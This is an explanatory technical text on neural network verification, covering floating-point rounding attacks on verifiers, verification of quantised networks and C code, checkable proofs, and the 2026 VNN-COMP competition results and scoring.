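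Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used these differences to refute finished proofs. Their main target was MIPVerify, a complete verifier that turns a robustness query into a mixed-integer linear program and passes it to Gurobi. They trained two small convolutional networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The attack has three steps:

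1. Take an image that the verifier has proved robust and darken it until the proof only just succeeds.
2. Use the verifier to find the allowed change that brings the network closest to a wrong answer. On paper the right class still wins, by a minute margin.
3. Add random changes of at most 0.0000002 to small patches of the resulting image, keep those that shrink the margin, and repeat up to 1,000 times.

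Such small changes alter the rounding, which shifts the scores almost at random. If the shift exceeds the margin, the program misclassifies an image that the verifier "proved" it would classify correctly.

The pair tested 32 images from each dataset with five ways of computing the convolutions, two on an ordinary processor and three on a graphics processor. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases. Of these, 32 used the Winograd algorithm, which is faster than the others but rounds less accurately. In 18 cases the program already misclassified the image from step 2, so the random search was unnecessary.

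These figures show that such a proof offers no guarantee against someone who can choose the inputs. They don't measure how often ordinary proofs are wrong, because the attack uses images chosen to have almost no margin. They also don't separate the verifier's rounding errors from the program's.

The looser bounds of CROWN, the bound-propagation method, gave some accidental protection. CROWN proved 29 of the 32 original digit images robust but none of the darkened ones. To get a false proof from CROWN, Jia and Rinard had to design the network too, and they gave it two outputs. In exact arithmetic, the first is always 0, because it comes from a ReLU neuron whose bias makes its largest possible sum exactly 0. The second is always 0.0000001, so it is always larger than the first, and CROWN proves this.

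Verifiers save time by merging layers whose ReLU neurons are always active into a single layer. The program that runs the network does not merge them, so it rounds differently. For some inputs, this difference lifts the first output above 0.0000001 and changes the class. Jia and Rinard found such inputs for all five implementations. A designer could also add a final layer that multiplies the scores by ten million, which would make them look normal and enlarge the error by the same factor. This matters when someone verifies a network from a supplier they don't trust.

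Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) at the University of Szeged also attacked a complete verifier through the design of the network. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, they built networks whose actual robustness differs from the robustness the verifier computes. They point out that a complete method's guarantee assumes a reliable verifier and a network that runs with unlimited precision.

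### What outward rounding settles

Outward rounding protects iSAT's unsat answers from the solver's own rounding errors, but those answers apply only to the real-valued network. The program that implements it may still violate the property.

For example, a network with one neuron computes y = max(0, x + 2^24) − 2^24 for x between 0.5 and 1. On paper this equals x, so the property y ≥ 0.5 is true, and a solver with sound arithmetic can prove it. But from 2^24 to 2^25, 32-bit floating-point numbers can represent only even integers, so the program rounds x + 2^24 down to 2^24 and returns 0 for every allowed input. With 64-bit floating-point numbers, the same network works as intended.

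Bánhelyi returned to this problem in 2025 with Szász and others, in work on deployed networks presented at the machine learning conference ICML. According to slides from Continental (2026), the German tyre maker, the main idea is that bound propagation is sensitive to numerical precision and to the order of operations. Continental calls the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 a "precision detector" because it gives 0 with 32-bit numbers and 1 with 64-bit numbers. Later layers could use this difference to switch the network's behaviour.

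The slides also contain an "order detector", which adds 2^53, 1 and 1 using 64-bit numbers:

| Order of addition | Program's result | Interval with outward rounding |
|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

Both intervals contain the exact sum, 2^53 + 2. But if the solver adds the two ones first and the program adds them last, the solver's interval does not contain the program's result. Balancing its sums made iSAT faster, but therefore also changed which program its intervals match most closely. iSAT3's exact floating-point reasoning can avoid this mismatch if the formula uses the program's precision and order of operations.

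The Szeged group has since developed an algorithm for changes in the order of addition and built it into two verifiers, FPSoundIBP and FPSoundSymbolic. According to the slides from February 2026, the work was still to be published.

A safety margin works only if someone has calculated a bound on the rounding error of the particular program. Jia and Rinard reject proving robustness for changes of up to 0.1 and claiming it only for changes of up to 0.09999, because the rounding error can be much larger than the margin. In the one-neuron network, the error reaches 1.

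Some incomplete verifiers do include such bounds, for programs that compute each weighted sum directly. Switching to the Winograd algorithm or to a less precise number format can invalidate the guarantee, so Jia and Rinard recommend specifying which implementations a verifier covers. If the solver used exact arithmetic, its results would apply only to a network that also runs in exact arithmetic, and Jia and Rinard knew of no deep-learning library that offers this.

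### Quantised networks

Another remedy is to simplify the network's own arithmetic. *Quantisation* replaces floating-point weights and neuron values with short integers, often of 4 to 8 bits, mainly to save computing power and memory. Integer sums come out the same in any order as long as nothing overflows, and the rounding rule becomes part of the network's definition.

A proof about the original network doesn't carry over. Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, give the example

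y = max(0, 2·x1 − 3·x2) + max(0, x1 + 4·x2)

with the property y ≥ 2.7. For x1 = 0.749 and x2 = 0.498, the output is 2.745. With six binary digits after the point, the inputs round down to 47/64 and 31/64 and the output falls to 2.6875, which violates the property. (The paper prints 2.6867, which isn't a multiple of 1/64.)

SMT solvers can represent the integers in such a network exactly as *bit-vectors*, rows of true/false variables. They translate each addition and multiplication into logical constraints on these variables and pass the result to a SAT solver. Giacobbe and colleagues verified their digit classifier this way.

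Quantisation makes verification harder in theory. In *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks*, Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2021) proved that verifying quantised networks is PSPACE-hard if the output condition may use bitwise logic. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory polynomial in the size of the input, however long the computation takes. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

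Their proof translates formulas with "for every" and "there exists" into networks. Take the claim "for every p there is a q such that exactly one of them is true". To show that it holds, one can list the right q for each p:

```
p:                      0 1
q:                      1 0
exactly one is true:    1 1
```

Each row fits into one bit-vector. The network outputs the constant 01 for p and takes the row for q as its input. The output condition applies the formula to all columns at once and requires the result to be a row of ones. The input 10 satisfies this condition, so the claim is true. With 20 "for every" variables, the rows have 1,048,576 columns, but the network's description stays short because it gives the width as a seven-digit number.

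The theorem has little bearing on the networks that people deploy, because it relies on neuron values with enormous numbers of bits. If the width is fixed at 8 bits, one can quickly check a counterexample by running the network, so the problem is back in NP. Henzinger and colleagues also note that their bitwise conditions go beyond the linear inequalities used in most practical properties.

A more practical obstacle is that linear programming, which helps so much with ReLU, is very inefficient on quantised activation functions because they are step functions with many steps.

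To speed up solving, the same paper first computes an interval for every neuron. The encoding can then leave out cases of the activation function that never occur and give each variable only the bits it needs. The encoding also reuses multiplications, for example by getting 6·x from shifting 3·x left by one bit.

The test network classifies handwritten digits with 6-bit arithmetic and has 96 hidden neurons and 52,650 parameters, the same layer sizes as in Giacobbe and colleagues' study. Each query allows every pixel's integer value to change by at most ε. The baseline is the earlier balanced encoding, and all three columns use the SMT solver Boolector, with either Lingeling or CaDiCaL as the SAT solver underneath:

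| | Baseline, Lingeling | Baseline, CaDiCaL | New encoding, CaDiCaL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved at ε = 1 | 64% | 93% | 100% |
| Solved at ε = 2 | 0% | 20% | 95% |
| Solved at ε = 3 | 0% | 2% | 74% |
| Solved at ε = 4 | 0% | 1% | 56% |
| Median time, solved queries | 8,803 s | 2,798 s | 5 s |
| Mean time, solved queries | 8,789 s | 3,931 s | 90 s |

The paper claims a speedup of up to three orders of magnitude. The medians in the outer columns fit this claim, but a factor of about three comes from changing the SAT solver. The means differ by a factor of only about 100. Each column's averages also cover a different set of solved queries, and the new encoding's set includes many harder ones, so the number of solved queries is the safer measure.

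Nearly all of the improvement from the new encoding comes from the interval analysis and from simplifying the activation functions by removing the cases that the intervals rule out. With all the features enabled, the solver settled 318 queries. It settled 88 without the simplified activation functions and 107 without the interval analysis. Leaving out the narrower variables or the reused multiplications reduced the total by only two or three queries.

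### Checking the C code itself

A more direct approach is to verify the source code. Sena and colleagues do this with ESBMC, which applies bounded model checking to C programs and passes the resulting formulas to an SMT solver. The user adds a few lines around the network's code:

```
float x1 = nondet_float();
float x2 = nondet_float();
assume(x1 >= 0 && x1 <= 2);
assume(x2 >= -0.5 && x2 < 0.5);
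/* the network computes y1 and y2 */
assert(y2 > y1);
```

The first two lines allow any input, the `assume` lines restrict it, and the `assert` line gives the condition the output must meet. ESBMC searches for an input that satisfies the assumptions and violates the assertion. For a quantised network, the team replaces each `+` and `*` with a function that simulates fixed-point arithmetic at the chosen precision.

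A separate program, Frama-C, computes a range for each intermediate variable, and the team adds these ranges as further `assume` lines. This reduces the search space, but a range that is too narrow would exclude real counterexamples without warning.

The team uses lookup tables for sigmoid and tanh neurons. The sigmoid table has 1,001 entries between −20 and 20, which keeps the error within 0.01. Each entry is a single value, whereas NeVer's boxes are ranges that contain the true value. The proof therefore covers a device that uses the same table, but not necessarily one that calculates the sigmoid another way.

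Sena and colleagues report results for 52 test cases and say that they can verify networks with hundreds of neurons in less than an hour. They compared solvers in detail on two much smaller networks. One sorts irises into three species and has seven hidden tanh neurons. The other recognises vowels in images of 5 by 5 pixels and has 14 hidden sigmoid neurons. Even on these networks, Yices was up to 100 times faster than Boolector, and Z3 failed to complete most runs.

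Balanced sums were again crucial for speed. Balancing a sum changes the order of its additions, which is harmless in their fixed-point arithmetic because addition there is exact apart from overflow. In floating-point code, reordering can change the result, as the order detector shows, so the formula may no longer match the program.

*NeuroCodeBench* is a collection of neural networks written in plain C for comparing software verifiers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) greatly expands it and concludes that verifying networks at this level is feasible in principle, but that existing tools can't handle the scale of the problem.

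The benchmark has also exposed faults in software verifiers, which gave wrong verdicts on neural network code even though they can reason exactly about floating-point numbers. Since the benchmark appeared, wrong verdicts have become much rarer in most leading tools and have disappeared from some.

According to the same paper, software verifiers still need built-in support for C's mathematical library, which supplies functions such as the exponential. They also need procedures designed for network code, and the team plans to adapt branch and bound and linear bounds to floating-point arithmetic.

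### Proofs that someone else can check

Running the network can confirm a sat answer, but an unsat answer needs a separate proof, such as those the 2011 extension of iSAT records. Isac, Barrett and colleagues added proof production to Marabou in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) and knew of no earlier neural network verifier that had it.

Their proof is a tree that follows the solver's case splits. The small ReLU network from the first section can serve as an example, with inputs x1 and x2 between 0 and 1, hidden values h1 and h2, and output y = h1 + h2. To prove that y stays below 1.2, the solver looks for y ≥ 1.2:

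```
lemma: h2 ≤ 1, because x1 + x2 − 1 ≤ 1
neuron 1 inactive:      y = 0 + h2 ≤ 1
neuron 1 active
    neuron 2 inactive:  y = x1 − x2 ≤ 1
    neuron 2 active:    y = (x1 − x2) + (x1 + x2 − 1) = 2·x1 − 1 ≤ 1
```

The tree has three end points, or leaves, and each contradicts y ≥ 1.2. For every leaf, the proof stores a list of multipliers, one per equation. In the last leaf, the multiplier is 1 for each of the equations y = h1 + h2, h1 = x1 − x2 and h2 = x1 + x2 − 1. Adding them gives y = 2·x1 − 1, which can't exceed 1. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever linear constraints contradict each other.

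The lemma at the top needs its own entry because it depends on the ReLU function, which a sum of linear equations cannot express. The checker confirms that the splits cover all cases, that each lemma follows an agreed rule and that the multipliers lead to a contradiction. It only has to multiply, add and compare, so it can be much simpler than the solver.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 queries about the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Marabou returned unsat for 113 of them. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, and only 77 failed the check, probably because of rounding. The general SMT solver cvc5 confirmed all 77, each in less than 20 seconds, using exact arithmetic, which is too slow for whole networks but practical for these small pieces.

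Recording the proofs added 5.7 percent to the running time on average, and checking them took 66.5 percent less time than solving. The team had switched off the parts of Marabou that could not yet record proofs, so the 5.7 percent doesn't include any speed lost by doing so. The proofs also don't cover Marabou's preprocessing of the query, so checking them would not reveal a mistake in that step.

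Proofs can take up a lot of memory because the solver records lemmas that it may never need. In the small example, it might also record h1 ≤ 1, although no leaf uses it. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) trace each contradiction back to the lemmas it depends on and delete the rest. They then look for lemmas that a contradiction uses but does not need. For instance, if the constraints in a leaf miss being satisfiable by 2 and one lemma accounts for only 1 of that, the contradiction still holds without that lemma.

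These are average results for the version that the paper presents as its best. Proof size counts the lists of multipliers for leaves and lemmas:

| Benchmark | Proof size before | After | Checking before | After | Change in solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 302,021 | 53,145 | 66.4 s | 8.2 s | +8% |
| Control certificates | 163,592 | 51,493 | 13.8 s | 2.8 s | +20% |
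| Handwritten digits | 49,202 | 11,550 | 1,633 s | 365 s | +10% |
| Wine classification | 55,343 | 34,847 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s | −1% |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,027 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s | +7% |
| Text classification | 55,067 | 10,063 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s | +8% |

Checking a proof can take longer than finding it. On the digit network, which has 1,750 ReLU neurons, the original proofs took 1,633 seconds to check and 1,278 seconds to find. With shorter proofs, checking took less time than finding.

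They also let the verifier finish more queries. Before the change, 57 of the 180 queries on the collision-avoidance networks ran out of memory at 16 gigabytes. With only the unused lemmas deleted, none did, and the number of solved queries rose from 123 to 151. The other 29 ran out of time.

A checked proof still concerns the network on paper. Isac and colleagues write that network verifiers assume an ideal mathematical implementation, and that modelling a specific implementation remains a challenge for the field. Their method also requires piecewise-linear activation functions, so it excludes sigmoids. It does not yet cover the linear bounds that make verifiers such as α,β-CROWN fast, because the proof would have to justify every bound on every neuron.

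## The annual competition of network verifiers

Developers now compare network verifiers mainly at the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, or VNN-COMP. It grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020, according to the VNN-COMP website. At the seventh edition, in Lisbon in July 2026, 11 teams entered 13 tools, compared with 7 ranked tools in 2025.

### Instances, files and hardware

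An *instance* consists of one network, one property and one time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances, such as one image classifier with 200 test images. The time limits within a benchmark should total no more than six hours, but two benchmarks in 2026 totaled 11.5 and 15 hours. Each tool has 116 seconds per instance on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, where Reluplex sometimes took hours for a proof.

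The participants vote on the proposed benchmarks. Those that at least half of the participants vote for form the regular track, which decides the main ranking. All others with at least one vote go into the extended track. In 2026 the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 instances, and the extended track had six benchmarks with 245 instances.

Every tool runs on a rented Amazon server, and each team picks one of three types that cost the same. One type has 64 virtual processors and no graphics card, and the other two have fewer processors and a graphics card. In 2026, ten of the 13 tools ran on the same type of server with a graphics card. The organisers also measure how long each tool takes to start, which ranged from about 1 to 11 seconds, and adjust its time limits accordingly.

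Each instance consists of a network file in ONNX, a general exchange format for trained networks, and a property file in VNN-LIB. VNN-LIB 1.0 was a subset of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers. A general SMT solver expects an SMT-LIB file to contain the whole problem, but a VNN-LIB file refers to a network stored elsewhere, so someone must translate the ONNX file into constraints before the solver can run the instance.

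Roy and colleagues list several faults of version 1.0. It had no formal grammar, so tools accepted incompatible variants of the language. It allowed only one network with one input and one output, and users could not specify which kind of numbers the solver should reason about. Proposers worked around such limits by moving part of the property into the network. For example, the property in a power grid benchmark involves sines and cosines, which the format could not express, so the proposers added layers to the network to compute them.

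Version 2.0, released in 2026, addresses these faults. In the new format, the query for the property y ≤ 1 on the small ReLU network from the first section looks like this, after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input  X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.0))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.0))
(assert (> Y[0] 1.0))
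```

If the user writes `real`, the solver may ignore rounding in the network, so its answer may not hold for the program. Writing `float32` instead makes the query about the network as it runs with 32-bit numbers.

A query can now also declare two networks and state that they are identical, or that they share a structure but have different weights. Users can then compare a network with its quantised version, or check whether a larger input always gives a larger output. The solver can also use the declared relationship to transfer bounds from one network to the other. All regular benchmarks in 2026 came in both versions of the format, and four of the six extended ones came only in version 2.0.

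### One wrong answer against fifteen right ones

A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero for a timeout or "unknown". To give every benchmark the same weight, the organisers divide a tool's points on each benchmark by the highest total any tool reached on it and multiply by 100. A negative total counts as zero.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 instances. Tool A answers 89 correctly and one incorrectly, so it has 890 − 150 = 740 points. Tool B answers 75, all correctly, and has 750. Tool B therefore scores 100 and tool A 98.7, although A gave 14 more correct answers.

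The same thing happened in 2026 on SoundnessBench, a benchmark with hidden counterexamples that ordinary attacks rarely find. α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one wrong answer, for 440 points. A newcomer called Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and no wrong ones, and won with 530 points.

Negative totals count as zero, so wrong answers on a benchmark can lose a tool no more than its score on that benchmark, but even that can change the ranking. On safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, NeuralSAT gave 963 correct and 86 wrong answers, for a total of −3,270 points. If it had returned "unknown" in those 86 cases, it would have scored 89 on the benchmark and finished third overall, about one point ahead of PyRAT, a verifier from the French research institute CEA-List.

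A year earlier, NeuralSAT had answered 1,070 safeNLP instances correctly and none wrongly. The reports for both years list the same version of the program. If that is accurate, the errors came from something outside the solver, such as new instances, the new file format or stricter checks.

An answer also counts as wrong if its counterexample fails the organisers' check, even if the property is false. Agate, an early-stage verifier, gave 955 wrong answers because a last-minute bug corrupted its counterexamples, and it scored zero despite 254 proofs.

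### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report these results for the regular track, where the highest possible score was 2,400:

| Place | Tool | Score | Instances solved (of 3,373) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
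| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

The first three places were the same in the extended track, where α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 600, Vibecheck 574 and PyRAT 478.

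The next table gives the number of instances that the top four solved on 14 of the 24 regular benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT | NeuralSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 186 | 186 | 186 | 183 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,080 | 1,047 | 963 |
| SAT formulas as networks | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 100 |
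| Stability of a drone controller | 80 | 80 | 80 | 8 | none |
| Photographs (CIFAR-100) | 200 | 160 | 158 | 119 | 137 |
| Photographs (TinyImageNet) | 200 | 177 | 178 | 110 | 136 |
| Classifiers trained for provable robustness | 60 | 38 | 33 | 16 | 20 |
| Very large image classifier (VGGNet16) | 18 | 18 | 16 | 15 | 15 |
| Distorted digits | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Databases and video streaming | 194 | 194 | 184 | 163 | 121 |
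| Power grids | 69 | 68 | 66 | 40 | 48 |
| Object detection | 72 | 66 | 64 | 50 | 64 |
| Vision transformers | 200 | 123 | 111 | 70 | 63 |
| Traffic signs | 45 | 36 | 22 | 1 | none |

More than half of α,β-CROWN's 65-point lead over Vibecheck comes from the traffic-sign benchmark, where its 14 extra counterexamples earned 39 points. On safeNLP, 14 extra answers would have earned only 1.3 points. Weighting all benchmarks equally keeps the large ones from deciding the result, but it also means that a few answers on a small one can add many points.

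The number of parameters in a network is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters, more than any other network in the competition, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, some of which let only a single pixel change and others all 150,528 input values. The vision transformers have fewer than 80,000 parameters, yet α,β-CROWN left 77 of their 200 instances unsolved. Their proposers had deliberately removed the images that simple bound propagation could verify, which left only the harder ones.

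Five of the benchmarks in the table contain smooth functions. The networks for distorted digits, databases and object detection have some sigmoids. The vision transformers use softmax, which turns scores into probabilities, and the power-grid networks combine sigmoids with squares, sines and cosines. The leading tools solved most of these instances. But every benchmark with sigmoids in the organisers' overview also contains ReLU neurons, and in the power-grid networks the smooth functions are used only to check the prediction. The results therefore give little evidence of how well the tools handle networks made up entirely of sigmoid neurons, like those Grundt and colleagues gave to iSAT.

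Konstantin Kaulen, one of the organisers, entered the tool SuperSimple as a baseline to show roughly how many instances are easy. It first searches for a counterexample with a standard attack, then tries two versions of CROWN's bounds, and stops if neither settles the question. It solved 46 percent of the regular instances without case splits or a graphics processor. It solved 149 of 150 instances on a malware-detection benchmark, so that benchmark can hardly separate good verifiers from basic ones any more. On CIFAR-100 it found 33 counterexamples but no proofs.

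### A verifier that an AI wrote

Vibecheck came second in its first year. Its developers, Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University, call it "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code from instructions in ordinary language. They built it over two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, mostly using the model Opus 4.8.

The program combines known techniques, including bound propagation with adjustable slopes, mixed-integer programming and several ways of representing sets of neuron values. Its developers describe its branch-and-bound solver for graphics processors as "maybe new".

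A human expert, Bak, guided this work. Bak co-developed the older verifier nnenum, proposed several of the benchmarks and is one of the competition's general chairs. Even so, Vibecheck overtook programs that had been developed for years, which is strong evidence that a small team can now build a competitive verifier quickly.

Vibecheck gave no wrong answers in either track, which matters particularly because an AI wrote its code. It correctly solved all 100 instances of a benchmark whose proposer knew the solutions in advance. The benchmark turns random SAT formulas, half satisfiable and half unsatisfiable, into ReLU networks, much as Katz and colleagues did in their NP-completeness proof. However, these results don't rule out a false proof on an instance for which nobody has found a counterexample.

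### When a counterexample counts

The organisers usually don't know the right answer to an instance. If two tools return conflicting answers, the one that returned sat must provide an input as evidence, and the organisers run the network on that input to check it. Rounding can make the result differ between computers, which complicates the check.

Earlier editions allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that violated the constraints by no more than a small tolerance. As a result, a counterexample could be accepted even when the property held. For example, the output of the small ReLU network never exceeds 1 when both inputs lie between 0 and 1, so the correct answer for y > 1 is unsat. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the inputs, however, a tool could submit x1 = 1.0001 and x2 = 0.5, which gives y = 1.0002. The organisers would then have to accept both this counterexample and a proof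 of unsat.

In 2025 the organizers published two sets of results, one with a tolerance of 0.000001 and one without, and used the set without it for the official placings. Figures from Kaulen and colleagues for the 200 CIFAR-100 instances show how much this choice mattered. In the official results, NNV received credit for 190 proofs and α,β-CROWN for 29 counterexamples. These add up to 219, so both tools earned points for opposite answers on at least 19 instances. With the tolerance, NNV had exactly 19 wrong answers and fell from first place to last on this benchmark.

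The safeNLP results were even less consistent. SobolBox, which looks for the network's extreme outputs by sampling, received credit for 795 proofs on the 1,080 instances, while α,β-CROWN received credit for 647 counterexamples. The two tools therefore contradicted each other on at least 362 instances. With the tolerance, SobolBox had 403 wrong answers instead of 21.

Under the 2026 rule, a submitted input must meet the input condition exactly. The organisers run the network on it with fixed versions of the software and check the output:

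- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample earns full points and refutes any tool that returned unsat.
- If the output misses a violation by at most 0.0001, the counterexample still earns full points but does not refute anyone.
- Otherwise it counts as a wrong answer.

The input x1 = 1.0001 would now fail. But x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5 give y = 1, which is within the output tolerance of y > 1, so a false counterexample and a correct proof could still both earn points. This seems to have happened in 2026 on an adaptive cruise control benchmark with 50 instances, where α,β-CROWN received credit for 34 proofs and Vibecheck for 17 counterexamples, a total of 51 answers.

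Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes the check reproducible, but the reference program also rounds, so a borderline counterexample might be valid with other software. The rule also sets different standards for the two kinds of answer, since a counterexample has to work on a real program but a proof may cover only the idealized mathematical network.

### Proofs without evidence

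A tool that returns unsat doesn't have to give evidence for its answer. The organisers count the answer as correct unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. A program that always returned unsat would end with a positive score on any benchmark where other tools refuted fewer than one in 16 of its answers.

The vision-transformer benchmark is especially prone to this problem because its proposers also removed nearly all images for which an attack found a counterexample. They warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. In 2026, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned unsat on all 200 instances and received the full score, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT proved only 35 CIFAR-100 instances, compared with 127 for α,β-CROWN, and 10 of its answers on other benchmarks were wrong. All 200 answers may be right, but the competition provides no evidence for the 77 that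 α,β-CROWN could not prove. Those 77 answers also reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark from 100 to 61.5.

Some entrants openly submit answers that are not proofs. SobolBox's developer describes its unsat answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since sampling can miss the highest output. For larger networks, NNV can use a statistical method with only probabilistic guarantees. The competition scores such answers like complete proofs, which favours tools that risk giving unproven answers when counterexamples are rare or hard to find.

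The organisers plan to use known answers where they exist, and in the longer term they aim to require a checkable proof for each unsat answer. They already stated both aims in 2025. Requiring proofs today could still exclude some of the fastest methods.

### What the ranking leaves out

Earlier editions awarded a time bonus, but speed no longer affects the score as long as a tool finishes within the limit. On one ACAS Xu instance, nnenum took 0.99 seconds, α,β-CROWN 2.4 seconds and NNV 98 seconds, and each earned 10 points. The ranking therefore measures how many queries a tool can answer when each has a limit of a few minutes or less. Someone with thousands of queries, or with a whole day for a single one, might prefer a different tool.

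Tuning is another concern, because a new user with an unfamiliar network may see weaker performance than the ranking suggests. Teams may set different parameters for each benchmark, and NNV's developers, for example, choose its method to suit each one. Teams also know most of the benchmarks well, since all 25 from 2025 returned in 2026, some in updated form, and only five were new. The α,β-CROWN team publishes its competition version only so that others can reproduce the results, and refers ordinary users to the main version.

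The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks, but this gave it no visible advantage over its closest rival, Vibecheck. On those seven, Vibecheck scored 646 points and α,β-CROWN scored 644.

The rankings are also a poor measure of progress over time. The organisers concluded in both 2025 and 2026 that bound propagation with branch and bound on graphics processors performs best, but scores depend on who enters and on the number of benchmarks, which rose from 16 to 24 in the regular track. α,β-CROWN solved 129 CIFAR-100 instances in 2025 and 160 in 2026, while its total on the vision transformers went from 125 to 123. Proposers can generate new instances from a random seed each year, so these changes may reflect different instances as well as better tools.

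Comparisons with the early years are even harder. In 2022, when the organisers introduced a common format for counterexamples and a fully automated evaluation, the penalty for a wrong answer was smaller than it is now. The CIFAR-100 benchmark had four networks that year, and only two of them remain. The organisers would like to add benchmarks to track progress from year to year, and to reduce tuning. They had already stated both goals in the 2025 report.

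The competition has no separate category for closed-loop control. A benchmark can pose such questions only if its proposer encodes the controlled system in the network file. The drone benchmark does this by replacing the drone's physics with a small ReLU network, so that a single query can check a Lyapunov condition. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of the benchmark's properties. Another benchmark checks whether safety certificates for nine control tasks remain valid from one step to the next. Neither benchmark tests how well a tool follows a controller through many steps of nonlinear motion, which the separate competition described earlier covers.

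No general SMT solver took part in VNN-COMP in 2025 or 2026, so the results include no direct comparison with iSAT3, dReal or MathSAT. SobolBox uses Z3, but only for auxiliary tasks such as reading the input limits. If someone entered iSAT3 with a translator for ONNX files, its unsat answers would count like any other tool's. A candidate solution would earn points only if an input from its box passed the organisers' check.

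## How much faster solving has become, and what the speed buys

Solver developers often describe progress as a speedup, such as "ten times faster", although VNN-COMP awards no extra points for speed. A speedup lets someone verify a larger network, but how much larger depends on how steeply the running time grows with the size of the problem.

### What a speedup measures

For a single instance, the speedup is

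s = T_old / T_new

where both solvers run on the same machine and return the same answer. One order of magnitude is a factor of 10, and two are a factor of 100.

For a set of instances, someone has to choose an average. In the 2015 cart-pole experiments, iSAT3 ran once with plain constraints and once with the special deduction functions. The times that Scheibler and colleagues report for the simple property give a speedup of 6 at one step, 264 at two steps and 1,650 at three. These three numbers have several averages:

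| Average | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 138 |
| Median | 264 |
| Arithmetic mean | 640 |
| Total old time divided by total new time | 688 |

All four are correct. The slowest run almost entirely determines the last one, whereas the geometric mean gives each ratio the same weight.

Timeouts distort the result further. At four steps, the plain version reached the 900-second limit and the version with special functions took 0.43 seconds, so the speedup is at least 2,093-fold and may be far higher. If the limit had been 60 seconds, the plain version would have finished only the one-step run, and the average speedup over finished runs would have been sixfold.

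Measured speed also depends on whether proof checking is counted. In *CaDiCaL 3.0*, Pollitt, Fleury and colleagues (2026) ran several SAT solvers on 400 competition formulas with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. CaDiCaL 3.0 found 170 unsatisfiable, and Kissat, a solver from the same group, found 168. When the limit also covered writing and checking a proof, the totals fell to 166 for CaDiCaL and 146 for Kissat. CaDiCaL adds hints to its proofs that make them quick to check.

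Finally, as with the SMT solvers of 2012 and 2023, running times from different years also reflect faster computers.

### The claim that iSAT3 is 10 to 100 times faster

Lindsey Kuper wrote in a 2016 footnote to *Thoughts on “An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks”* that iSAT3 was apparently one to two orders of magnitude faster than iSAT on average. The abstract of the 2013 workshop paper by Scheibler, Kupferschmid and Becker gives the same figure, but with "typically" instead of "on average", so it can leave out instances that gained nothing, which an average would include.

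The abstract attributes the speedup to improvements in various parts of iSAT, all switched on together, but doesn't mention iSAT3. Scheibler makes the connection in the solver's manual of December 2013, citing the paper for iSAT3's new core, which works on literals and preprocesses formulas more thoroughly. The University of Freiburg describes the same two changes on iSAT3's project page but gives no figure for speed.

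The abstract also doesn't name the benchmarks or give their number or the time limit. Its stated motivation is embedded systems with digital and analog parts. The measurement probably didn't include neural networks, since two years later Scheibler and colleagues presented the cart-pole study as their first attempts at verifying learned controllers. The figure is therefore weak evidence of iSAT3's speed on networks, and it doesn't separate the gain due to the literals from the gain due to the preprocessing.

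### What a hundredfold speedup buys

Suppose the figure did apply to networks, at its upper end of 100. If a solver needs b times as long for each further step of a control loop, its running time for k steps is

T(k) = a · b^k

for some constant a. A solver that is s times faster needs a · b^k / s. Within the same time limit it therefore gets further by

log_b(s) steps.

The time limit and the constant a cancel out, so only the speedup and the growth factor matter.

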